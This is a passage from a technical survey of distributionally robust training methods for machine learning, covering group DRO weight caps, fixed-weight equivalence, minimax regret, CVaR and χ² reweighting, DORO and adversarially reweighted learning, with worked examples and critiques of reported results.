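On Waterbirds, the adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. The 1.1-point gain on CelebA is weak evidence of an improvement, since Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of about 2.3 points for a similar CelebA score. They also expected a smaller gain on CelebA because the penalty on large parameters had already reduced the differences between groups. They did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty had not helped.

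### When the weights collapse

The feedback in the worked example works only if the model can lower the third group's loss. If the loss stays high, for instance because many labels are wrong, that group's weight keeps growing until the other groups have almost no influence on training. Sampling noise can also distort the weights, since a batch may contain only one or two examples from a small group, or none.

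Capping the weights prevents a single group whose loss can't be brought down from taking all the weight. Soma et al. and Zhang et al. both consider a cap of 1/k on each group's weight, which turns the objective into the average loss of the k worst groups. With k = 2, the groups in the worked example with losses of 1.2 and 0.4 would each get half the weight.

A penalty on uneven weights has a softer effect. Cao and colleagues put it inside the maximization:

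max over q of [Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) − ν D(q)]

Here D(q) measures how far q is from equal weights, and ν sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_g q_g log(m q_g). The best weights are then proportional to exp(L_g/ν). For the losses in the worked example and ν = 1, they are 0.155, 0.209, 0.465 and 0.171, however long the losses stay constant. With ν = 0.2, the third group gets 97% of the weight, the same share as after 50 steps without a penalty.

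In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) report that a KL penalty improved the classification of chest scans. One task was to detect COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, with each hospital as a group. The other was to distinguish between three lung conditions and healthy lungs, with eight groups formed from gender and diagnosis. The scores are F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, averaged over classes and over hospitals in the first task or genders in the second. The strength of the penalty is α.

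| Task | Plain group DRO | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, four hospitals | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.726 | 0.835 |
| Four diagnoses, two genders | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.815 |

Scores were 0.018 and 0.011 higher with the best penalty, but the evidence that the penalty caused the gains is weak. The results vary erratically as α increases, and Johnny and colleagues chose the best value on the same small validation sets (308 and 155 scans) that they used to report the results. The printed equations add α times the KL divergence to the model's loss, but that term does not depend on the network's parameters, so it cannot affect their gradient. The term is also absent from the formula for updating the group weights. Unless the code differs from the equations, α should have had no direct effect on either update, and the differences in scores may be mostly noise.

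The worst hospital's score barely changed, from 0.483 without the penalty to 0.489 with the best one. Johnny and colleagues suspect a difference in scanners or imaging protocols, but their validation set contains no COVID-19 patients from this hospital. Any model that makes even one false alarm there therefore gets an F1 of zero for COVID-19, which limits the hospital's score to 0.5.

Their update also treats a group missing from a batch as having zero loss, so its weight shrinks. Only 5 of the 734 training scans for the second task show women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. If the batches of eight scans are random, about 95% contain none of the five. Women with adenocarcinoma, another lung cancer, account for 125 scans and appear in about 78% of batches. The squamous group's loss would have to be roughly 15 times the adenocarcinoma group's for its weight to keep up.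 Sagawa and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling every group equally often.

### Smoothing the losses and limiting the weights

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) change several parts of the algorithm at once. They fine-tuned language models to label patient-clinician messages with nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and used the codes as groups. Some codes are rare, so a batch of three examples provides little evidence about most groups.

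The method keeps a running average of each group's loss and leaves that average unchanged when the group is missing from a batch. It divides the averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, so that the update depends on each group's relative difficulty. The usual exponential update never reduces a weight to exactly zero, so Fodeh and colleagues replace it with one based on Tsallis entropy, which can do so.

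The resulting weights do not multiply the losses directly. With G groups, the method computes how far a group's weight is above an equal share,

e_g = (G q_g − 1) / (G − 1), or zero if this is negative

and then multiplies the group's loss by 1 + (U − 1) e_g^γ. The ceiling U was between 10 and 30 in the experiments, and γ was 0.75. A group with no more than an equal share keeps a multiplier of one. With U = 10, the third group in the worked example would have a multiplier of 9.7 after 50 steps at unchanged losses. Its raw weight, by comparison, is 245 times that of the easiest group.

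The table gives the F1 scores for the codes, on a scale from 0 to 100, for four of Meta's Llama models.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models, and STaR-DRO recovered the loss. STaR-DRO scored 1.1 to 2.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the three larger models but no higher on the smallest, although Fodeh and colleagues claim an improvement at all four sizes. On the more detailed labels below the codes, it outscored ordinary fine-tuning by 0.3 to 1.5 points at every size.

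They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the 3-billion-parameter model. The full method was 1.13 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Without the limit on the multipliers, it was 0.55 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. The gain fell to 0.07 points without the running averages and to 0.27 without the rescaling. The limit on the multipliers therefore seems to matter most for accuracy, but these are small differences from a single model.

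Fodeh and colleagues measure robustness by each group's validation loss rather than its accuracy. The average loss across groups was 0.328 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, 0.301 for standard group DRO and 0.293 for STaR-DRO. Standard group DRO lowered the average group loss, but its F1 score also fell by 2.1 points, so a lower group loss does not prove that the labels are better.

### Group weights in private training

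Differentially private training limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the sum. Clipping counteracts group weights, because a gradient already at the maximum length is cut back to that length even if a group weight makes it ten times longer.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) solves this by changing how many examples each group contributes. A group g with weight q_g supplies a share q_g of every batch, so its gradients don't need to be multiplied by the weight. Sampling a group more heavily would reveal more about its members, so the method also adjusts the maximum gradient length for each group to keep the privacy guarantee the same. It updates q periodically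 from noisy measurements of the group losses.

They compared it with ordinary private training and with private training that multiplies the losses by group weights. The datasets were handwritten digits with few eights, CelebA with gender as the class to predict, and bank account applications that may be fraudulent. The table shows worst-group accuracy under the same privacy guarantee.

| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
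|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private training | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| Weighted losses | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| Adaptive sampling and clipping | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

The new method also had the highest average accuracy over groups on all three datasets. Its advantage over weighted losses was large on CelebA but smaller than one standard deviation on bank fraud, where even the best result was below 50% on a yes-or-no question.

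Mixing groups within each batch also makes the updates steadier. An earlier private algorithm by Zhou and Bassily draws each batch from a single group, so its updates vary because the groups differ, and a larger batch does not remove that variation. On the digits, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues measured about 100 times less sampling variance with their mixed batches. Very small groups remain a problem because the privacy guarantee limits how much any one person can contribute, and a group of a few people can contribute only a few times that amount.

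## When fixed weights can match group DRO

Group DRO keeps changing its group weights during training but ends with a single model. Ordinary training with the right fixed weights might produce the same model, as it does in the following example.

A model has to predict one number, θ, for everybody. In group A the outcome is always 0. In group B it averages 1, with noise of variance 0.4 around that average. Group B makes up 10% of the training data. With squared error, the expected losses are

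L_A(θ) = θ²  and  L_B(θ) = (1 − θ)² + 0.4

If group B has a share q of the total weight, weighted training minimizes (1 − q) L_A + q L_B, and the best prediction is θ = q.

| Method | Weight on B | Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| Balanced weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Group DRO | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Group DRO gives a prediction of 0.7 because a higher prediction would raise the loss on A above 0.49, and a lower one would raise the loss on B above 0.49. Static weights of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B give the same model. Each example from B then counts as much as 21 examples from A, compared with 9 under balanced weights.

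### Why convex problems have such weights

Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist whenever a problem meets these conditions:

- For every example, the loss is a continuous and convex function of the parameters. On the graph of a convex function, the straight line between two points never runs below the curve. Linear regression with squared error and logistic regression qualify, but deep networks do not.
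- The set of allowed parameters is convex and compact, which means that it contains every point between two of its members, has a finite extent and includes its own boundary. Capping the length of the parameter vector is enough. Without a cap, logistic regression may have no best model at all, since on perfectly separable classes longer parameters always lower the loss.
- The set of possible test distributions is also convex and compact. Mixtures of a fixed list of groups satisfy this, because blending two mixtures gives another mixture.

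Let θ* be a model with the lowest worst-case loss. Under these conditions, their Proposition 1 guarantees that the set contains a distribution Q* for which θ* minimizes the average loss. In group DRO, Q* is a mixture of the groups with proportions q*_g, so the static weight for group g is q*_g / α_g, where α_g is the group's share of the training data.

The proof treats training as a game. Write h(θ, Q) for the expected loss of model θ under distribution Q, which is convex in θ and linear in Q. For such games, it makes no difference who moves first:

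min over θ of max over Q of h(θ, Q) = max over Q of min over θ of h(θ, Q)

On the left, an opponent picks the worst distribution for a finished model. On the right, the opponent has to commit to a distribution before anyone fits the model. Let Q* be the opponent's best commitment. Then

max over Q of h(θ*, Q) ≥ h(θ*, Q*) ≥ min over θ of h(θ, Q*)

The two outer quantities are the two sides of the equality above, so all three are equal and θ* minimizes the loss under Q*.

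In the worked example, the best model for a share q has an average loss of q(1 − q) + 0.4q. This loss is 0.13 at ERM's share of 0.1 and 0.45 at a share of 0.5, and it peaks at 0.49 when q = 0.7. The right weights are therefore the group shares for which the lowest achievable average loss is highest.

By Proposition 1, θ* minimizes the weighted loss, but there may be other minimizers. Suppose the worked example used absolute error and had no noise. Group DRO would predict 0.5, with a loss of 0.5 on each group. Under equal weights, every prediction from 0 to 1 has the same average loss, including 0, which gives group B a loss of 1. Under unequal weights, the minimizer is 0 or 1. A strictly convex objective avoids this problem because it has only one minimizer. Squared error was strictly convex in the original example, and adding a squared penalty on the parameters makes the objective strictly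 convex for any convex loss.

### What is left without convexity

Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex problem in which no fixed weights match group DRO. It has two equally common data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution θ* has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

They draw the loss curves without giving a formula, but simple numbers reproduce the effect. Suppose the first point has loss 0 at θ_1 and 1 at θ_2, the second point has loss 1 at θ_1 and 0 at θ_2, and both have loss 0.6 at θ*, which lies between θ_1 and θ_2. For any weights that sum to 1, the weighted loss is 0.6 at θ*, the second point's weight at θ_1, and the first point's weight at θ_2. One of the two weights is at most 0.5, so θ* never minimizes the weighted loss. If the losses were convex, neither point could have a loss above 0.5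 halfway between θ_1 and θ_2, so θ* would not minimize the worst-case loss.

Słowik and Bottou (2021) prove a weaker connection in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*. For finitely many groups with differentiable losses, every local minimum of the DRO objective is a stationary point of some mixture of the groups, meaning that the gradient of the mixture's loss is zero there. If the gradient were nonzero for every mixture, some small step would lower every group's loss, including the worst group's, so the point could not be a local minimum. Under further conditions, they extend the result to infinite families of distributions, such as all barely visible alterations of a set of images.

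A stationary point can also be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give the example of two groups with the losses

C_1(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw²  and  C_2(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and ε is tiny. The larger of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. Only equal weights make the gradient zero there, but the equally weighted loss has a peak at that point and falls to about 0.12 at w = 2 and w = −2. Training with equal weights moves away from the DRO solution.

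The usual DRO algorithms have the same difficulty. Słowik and Bottou analyze one that alternates between training on the current mixture and adding weight to the groups with high losses. In the tanh example, it jumps between two solutions, each favouring a different group. Small alternating steps, as in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, would not settle at w = 0 either, since a linear approximation shows them drifting outwards wherever the mixture's loss curves downwards. Słowik and Bottou conclude that, in practice, such an algorithm differs little from minimizing the loss on a well-chosen mixture.

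They also expect these awkward points to be rare in large networks, because earlier measurements found the loss nearly flat in most directions and curving upwards in a few. They argue this from general properties of networks and do not test it on DRO itself.

### Every set of weights implies a tolerated gap

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, for which they add a constant r_g for each group to the DRO problem:

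min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) − r_g]

A local minimum of any fixed mixture is also a local minimum of this calibrated problem if each r_g is set to the model's loss on group g at that minimum. In the worked example, ERM has losses of 0.01 on group A and 1.21 on group B. With these losses as the constants, calibrated DRO also predicts 0.1. ERM therefore behaves like a version of DRO that allows group B's loss to be 1.2 higher than group A's.

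The constants come from the solution itself, so the converse doesn't help in finding a model, but it does show what someone accepts by choosing a set of weights. Few people could judge whether 9 or 21 is the right relative weight for an example from group B, but people might have a view on how much more loss to allow on group B. Słowik and Bottou prefer constants to weights for this reason, and they point to two natural choices. Equal constants give ordinary group DRO. Setting each constant to the best loss the model could reach on that group alone gives a method that handles noise differently.

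### Loss that no model can remove

Suppose the noise in group B has variance 1.2 instead of 0.4. The loss on B is then at least 1.2 for any prediction, while the loss on A is at most 1 for predictions between 0 and 1. B is the worst group throughout that range, so group DRO gives it all the weight and predicts 1. Compared with predicting 0.5, this lowers the loss on B from 1.45 to 1.2 and raises the loss on A from 0.25 to 1.

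The average outcome in B is 1 in both versions, so there is nothing new to learn about the group. DRO responds to noise that no prediction can remove, and the fit to group A gets worse as a result. Słowik and Bottou describe a realistic version, in which one group's pictures come from bad cameras. DRO may then improve performance slightly on those pictures while making it much worse on all the others.

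*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes the same objection with a choice between two predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. One group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst-group loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Relative to 0.3, this choice lowers the loss on the coin-toss group by 0.03 but raises it by 0.21 on the group without noise.

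The trade-off between the groups' accuracies can be better when the groups differ in ways that a model can learn. In an illustration by Słowik and Bottou, a linear classifier trained with ERM is right on 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority, and DRO changes this to 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, counting the two groups equally, but overall accuracy would fall if the majority made up more than about 63% of the population.

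Agarwal and Zhang propose to minimize the worst regret instead of the worst loss:

min over θ of max over g of [R_g(θ) − R_g*], where R_g* = min over θ of R_g(θ)

A group's regret is the extra loss it incurs from sharing a model with the other groups. In the worked example, R_A* is 0 and R_B* is the noise variance, so A's regret is θ² and B's is (1 − θ)². These are equal at θ = 0.5, whether the variance is 0.4 or 1.2. Balanced weights gave the same prediction, but only because there is one group on each side. With a second group like A, balanced weights would predict 1/3, while minimax regret would still predict 0.5.

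Minimax regret lacks the guarantee that motivated group DRO. With a noise variance of 1.2, the minimax regret model has a loss of 1.45 on a population containing only group B, compared with 1.2 for the DRO model. DRO is still the better choice for someone who must keep the actual loss low in every possible population.

Agarwal and Zhang use three candidate models to show that minimax regret can also lead to a poor choice. The table uses 0.01 for a small constant in their example.

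| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f_2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f_3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects f_2, which is 0.01 better than f_3 on group 1 but 0.5 worse on group 2. DRO selects f_3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects f_2 because it measures regret on group 1 against a baseline of 0, which only f_1 reaches, and f_1 fails on group 2.

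R_g* is the best loss that a given family of models can reach on a group with the inputs available, so it reflects more than noise. It is also high if the model is too simple for the group or the group's data are bad. Subtracting it then hides a loss that better data or a better model could reduce. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend checking whether each group's best achievable performance is acceptable before using DRO. If it is not, the next step is to find out why, since no shared model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone.

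### Estimating the baseline

Nobody knows R_g* in advance, and errors in estimating it shift the solution. With a noise variance of 1.2, the correct baseline for group B is 1.2 and the prediction is 0.5. An estimate of 1.0 would move the prediction to 0.6, and an estimate of 1.4 would move it to 0.4.

Agarwal and Zhang use the lowest training loss that any model in the family reaches on each distribution as the baseline to subtract. This baseline is too low when a group is small, because a model can fit some of the noise. For example, a correctly specified linear model with 50 features and an intercept, fitted to 56 examples, has an average training loss of only about 9% of the noise variance. For a network that memorizes each group, every baseline would be zero and minimax regret would reduce to DRO. Estimating the baseline on held-out data avoids this error but can make the baseline too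 high, because a model trained on few examples does worse than the best possible model.

When a group is small, Słowik and Bottou suggest training on data from the other groups as well. They give the small group weight 1 and all other groups a smaller weight, which they choose by performance on the small group's validation data. They use the resulting performance as the baseline. This still requires enough examples from the small group for a reliable validation score.

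In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out how much data the baselines require when losses are convex and new examples are available from every group. Their method first trains a separate model for each of m groups, then measures each model's loss on fresh examples, and finally runs group DRO with these losses subtracted. With T examples per group in each stage, it uses 3mT examples in total, and the error shrinks in proportion to √(log m / T), the same order as for group DRO without baselines.

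The staged method has no usable model until the last stage. A second version can be stopped at any time because it trains the m separate models alongside the shared one, so four groups require five models. At each step, it draws one example from every group and raises the group's weight according to the shared model's loss minus the group's separate model's loss on that example. The separate models are poor at first, which biases the weights, but the bias shrinks quickly enough to leave the rate almost unchanged.

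Using the same example for both losses cancels much of the noise. If an outcome in group B is 1 + e and the separate model has learned to predict 1, the difference in squared error is (θ − 1)² − 2(θ − 1)e, which no longer contains the e² term that made the group look hard. The cancellation can also speed up convergence. For squared error and a convex family of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the worst regret can approach zero at a rate of 1/n if some model has zero regret on every group. They also construct a case in which the worst loss of the DRO model approaches its optimum no faster than about 1/√n.

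### Assuming one test distribution

Fixed weights are easier to justify if the designer already knows the test distribution. Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, argue that estimating one distribution is then enough. They derive a formula for the importance weight of each example from five assumptions:

- Every kind of example in the test data also occurs in the training data.
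- Examples with the same class and attribute have the same distribution in training and testing.
- In the test data, all L attribute values are equally common within each class.
- The class proportions do not change.
- The training data consist of a part that resembles the test data, with share p_0, and a part in which the attribute always matches the class.

The only remaining unknown is the probability that an example's attribute matches its class, given the example and its class label. Shen and Zhao estimate this probability with a model, using attribute labels if available. When the attribute is obvious from the example, the assumptions imply a weight of 1 / [p_0 + (1 − p_0)L] for a match and 1/p_0 for a mismatch.

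In Waterbirds, 5% of the birds in each class appear on the unusual background, so p_0 is about 0.1 and the weights are 0.53 and 10. Waterbirds on land get 11.6% of the total weight, compared with 25% under group balancing, because the formula leaves the class imbalance in place. Shen and Zhao report that p_0 = 0.85 worked well when they did not know the true share. Taken literally, this value would give weights of 0.87 and 1.18, which is close to ERM, so 0.85 may be the share of the other part.

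The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, in the tests that used attribute labels. In the digits dataset, 99.5% of the training images show the digit in its associated colour.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.1% | 67.8% | 48.2% |
| Resampling | 66.4% | 80.7% | 62.2% |
| Group DRO | 9.0% | 83.6% | 56.5% |
| Shen and Zhao | 84.6% | 83.2% | 43.3% |

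Shen and Zhao's method won clearly on the digits, which fit its assumptions closely, and tied with group DRO on Waterbirds. It did worse than ERM on CivilComments, where toxicity and the mention of an identity are almost unrelated, so the dataset has hardly any part in which the attribute matches the class. The comparison also disadvantages group DRO, because Shen and Zhao selected all models by average validation accuracy. This suits their method, which aims at average performance on one test distribution and has no guarantee for the worst group.

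### Finding the weights

Without a known test distribution, the designer has to find q*. In the worked example, q* is (1 + σ²)/2 for a noise variance σ² of up to 1. This does not depend on group B's 10% share, so q* cannot be found by counting examples. Sagawa and colleagues point out that, in general, computing the right weights means solving the dual of the DRO problem, in which the opponent moves first, and that this is no easier than DRO itself. They regard inverse group size as a heuristic. On MultiNLI, weighting by inverse group size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO, apparently because the model fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

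Alternatively, the designer can search for the weights by training a model with each candidate set and keeping the one with the lowest worst-group loss on validation data. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, the search requires 11 models for two groups, 286 for four and 3,003 for six. The two-level optimization of Holstege and colleagues avoids the grid but still requires refitting the model repeatedly.

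Minimax regret requires the same kind of work, since the argument for convex problems still holds when constants are subtracted from the group losses. Agarwal and Zhang state, without assuming convexity, that suitable weights exist, but this is not true in general for a single model. In the two-point example above, the best loss on each point is 0, so regret equals loss and no weights lead to θ*. Their algorithm returns a random choice among the models it has trained, and the equivalence holds for random choices. Picking θ_1 or θ_2 by a coin toss gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both points, lower than the 0.6 of θ*.

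In a convex problem, the average of the group weights over a long group DRO run approximates an optimal q*. A designer can freeze this average for later training runs, much as some language-model developers do with data mixtures computed by group DRO. The frozen weights are right only for the model family, data and regularization that produced them, because changing any of these can change which group is hardest to fit.

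## Adversarial reweighting without group labels

Group DRO protects only groups that are labelled in the training data. Those labels are often missing, and sometimes the law restricts collecting them. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give the example of American creditors, who must lend fairly but in most cases may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex. Adversarial reweighting instead uses an adversary that raises the weights of high-loss examples, in the hope that many come from a neglected group.

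### Any sufficiently large part of the data

Without a limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) lets it reweight the examples freely as long as the new distribution stays close to the training distribution. Duchi and Namkoong studied a family of such limits in the same year. In the two that are commonly used, each of the n training examples has a nonnegative weight w_i, and the weights average one.

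Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps every weight at 1/α. The adversary then does best by giving the maximum weight to the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, so the objective is the average loss over that worst fraction. An equivalent formula turns the adversary's maximization into a minimization:

CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of [η + (1/α) × average of max(ℓ_i − η, 0)]

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

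The χ² ball instead limits how far the weights stray from one on average:

(1/n) Σ (w_i − 1)² ≤ r

The worst-case weights in the ball are proportional to max(ℓ_i − η, 0) for some threshold η, unless r is large enough to allow all the weight to go on the example with the highest loss. Unlike CVaR's weights, these weights are larger for an example far above the threshold than for one just above it. Hashimoto and colleagues chose this ball because it is easy to optimize and did better than similar ones in their tests.

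With CVaR, or with a large enough χ² ball, the adversarial objective is at least as high as the loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the data, including groups nobody has thought of. This is because the adversary could give each member of a group with share p the weight 1/p and everyone else zero. CVaR allows these weights, and so does a χ² ball of radius 1/α − 1, since their average squared distance from one is 1/p − 1. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is larger when α is below one half.

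An upper bound can be far too high, though. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, it is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. Otherwise, the worst fraction contains hard examples from across the groups, as well as errors in the data. Suppose that eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, one from a rare group has a loss of 1.0, and a mislabelled one has a loss of 5.0. The worst tenth then contains only the mislabelled example.

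| Method | Eight easy examples | Rare-group example | Mislabelled example | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.68 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.00 |
| χ² ball, r = 4 | 17% | 14% | 69% | 3.61 |

CVaR puts half its weight on the mislabelled example, and the χ² ball puts over two thirds there. Both rows use the limit that covers groups of 20% or more. The rare group is 10% of the data, so the CVaR guarantee requires α = 0.1, and at that setting the mislabelled example gets all the weight. The guarantee still holds, since the CVaR loss of 5.0 is above the rare group's loss of 1.0, but the rare group gets no weight in training.

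### Removing the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues tested whether such examples explain why DRO often does badly on real data. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. On the original 5,049 training examples, both forms of DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training. Training and test losses fell steadily for both methods, so the optimizer was evidently working.

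Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining data. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the procedure probably also removed people who were correctly labelled but hard to predict. In a cleaner second test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset. ERM got only slightly worse, but both forms of DRO got much worse.

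The proposed remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that a fraction ε of the training data may be arbitrary outliers. In each batch, DORO drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or the χ² objective to the rest. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.2, it would drop the mislabelled example above and give the rare-group example 56% of the weight. With ε = 0.2, it would drop both. DORO identifies outliers by loss alone, so it works only if they have higher losses than the rare group and ε is close to their true share.

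There is a guarantee for DORO too. If σ² bounds the mean squared loss on clean data, the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

For a smallest group of 1% and 1% outliers, the second quantity is about 30σ, which is too high to be of much use.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues used 4 overlapping groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets, so their CelebA results are not comparable with results for the usual four groups.

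| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO beat the matching form of DRO in all six comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them. Zhai and colleagues also claim higher average accuracy throughout, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.9% with χ²-DRO to 82.2% with χ²-DORO, compared with 95.0% for ERM. DORO made training steadier, but still less steady than ERM on CelebA, where the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points for CVaR, 16.8 for CVaR with DORO and 8.6 for ERM.

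The smallest CelebA group has about 0.8% of the data, so the guarantee requires an α of at most about 0.008. But in a test with ε fixed at 0.01, both versions of DORO did best at α = 0.25. Spreading the weight over a quarter of the data seems to have helped more than keeping the formal guarantee for the smallest group. Finding good settings also required group labels. Zhai and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and none of the label-free rules they tried was satisfactory.

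### When the adversary changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, even with clean data, training against an adversary of this kind can produce the same classifier as ERM.

Their main result concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Because the loss has only two values, the adversary can raise it only by moving weight from correct predictions to wrong ones, and the highest error it can reach depends only on the average error rate. Under CVaR with α = 0.2, for instance, an average error rate of 5% becomes 25%, 6% becomes 30%, and anything from 20% up becomes 100%.

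CVaR on the 0-1 loss does not depend on which groups the errors fall in. On Waterbirds, classifying by background alone gives a training error of 5% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. A classifier that was wrong on 6% of each group would have a worst-group accuracy of 94%, but minimizing CVaR would still select the background rule because its overall error is lower.

Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence balls, which include the χ² and KL-divergence balls. Below an adversarial error of 100%, the adversarial and average error rates rank classifiers in the same order, so the same classifiers minimize both. Classifiers whose adversarial error reaches 100% all tie on that measure. Choosing hyperparameters by adversarial error rate therefore amounts to choosing them by average error rate.

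The results are weaker for the smooth losses used in training, such as cross-entropy. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is fully known, the adversarial problem has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. This holds for the usual classification losses and a differentiable f. With finite data and any model that outputs a single number, a stationary point of adversarial training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes badly wrong predictions more heavily. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and doesn't by itself target any group.

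The adversary can still help in practice. A real network trains on limited data for a limited time, and under those conditions a steeper loss can produce a different classifier. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 12.5 points over ERM, but the theory gives no reason to expect such a gain in general.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They therefore tie the weights together: the user sorts the training data into categories, and all the examples in a category get the same weight. This resembles group DRO, except that the category proportions have to stay within a set distance of the training proportions. For the χ² ball with a small radius r, the objective becomes

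average loss + √r × (standard deviation of the category losses)

so a model pays for doing unusually badly on some categories.

Twelve tests on linear classifiers compared ERM with an unrestricted adversary and a restricted one. Eight tests used classes as the categories, and four used finer subcategories. Each method was judged by its error rate under the worst allowed shift in category proportions. The unrestricted adversary did worse than ERM in nine tests and better in two, while the restricted adversary did better than ERM in eleven. In a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the unrestricted adversary and 22.5% for the restricted one. The restricted adversary's average error on that task was 5 percentage points higher than ERM's. Somebody has to label the finer subcategories, so using them brings back the need for group labels.

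### An adversary that has to generalize

Lahoti and colleagues' adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) also links the weights of different examples, but it needs no group labels. The weight of an example is a function of its input x and class y, so similar examples get similar weights. ARL assumes that membership in a hidden group is often correlated with the other data, as race is with postcode.

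Lahoti and colleagues express this through computationally identifiable groups. Given a family F of functions that map an example (x, y) to 0 or 1, a group is computationally identifiable if some function in F equals 1 for exactly the members of the group. A richer family can identify more groups, and eventually single examples.

ARL replaces the 0 or 1 with a number between them. The adversary is a network that outputs f_i for example i, and the example's weight is

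λ_i = 1 + n f_i / Σ_j f_j

For four examples with outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The two networks take turns updating their parameters, the learner to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it.

The formula limits how much the adversary can shift the weights. The weights always sum to 2n, and n of that total comes from the constant 1 that every example receives, so ARL minimizes an equal blend of the ordinary average loss and the adversary's weighted average loss. In the ten-example case, an adversary that could isolate the mislabelled example would give it at most 55% of the total weight, and the other nine would keep 5% each.

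A good adversary should not be able to isolate a single odd example. A deep network can draw a tight boundary around one, but a linear adversary, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function, can only raise the weights gradually in one direction across the whole dataset. It gains from this only if many examples with high losses lie in the same direction, and scattered labelling errors do not. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary did best on their three small datasets, and they warn that more expressive ones may overfit to outliers.

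That weakness is a problem for groups defined by a combination of class and attribute. Suppose a linear adversary received only the bird type and the background in Waterbirds. It would score each example by adding one number for the bird type and one for the background, so the scores of the two small groups would have the same sum as those of the two large groups. The adversary therefore could not give both small groups more weight than both large groups.

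### How ARL performed

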